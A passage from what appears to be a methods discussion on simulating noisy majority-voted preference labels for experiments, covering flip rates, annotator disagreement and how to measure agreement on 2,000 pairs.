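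The simplest way to simulate majority-voted labels is to draw three labels per pair and take the vote, which handles close and clear pairs correctly without a separate setting. Because pairs vary in difficulty, voting lowers the pair-dependent flip rate among crowdworkers only from about 27 to about 20 percent. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, a vote of three is still wrong 43 percent of the time.

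These rates are too high for experiments that start with imperfect labels. If simulated annotators already disagree, they need only enough added noise to reach the human level, which would have been 12 percent for AlpacaFarm's annotators. Crowdsourced human labels are realistic without added noise, so flipping any of them is a stress test.

A researcher can measure the agreement rate in any of these setups by running the labeling procedure twice on the same 2,000 pairs, with fresh random draws, and counting how often the two labels match. The standard error is about 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish simulated annotators who agree 55, 65 or 75 percent of the time. Publishing that rate next to the flip rate would let readers compare the experiment with human data, whatever procedure produced the noise.
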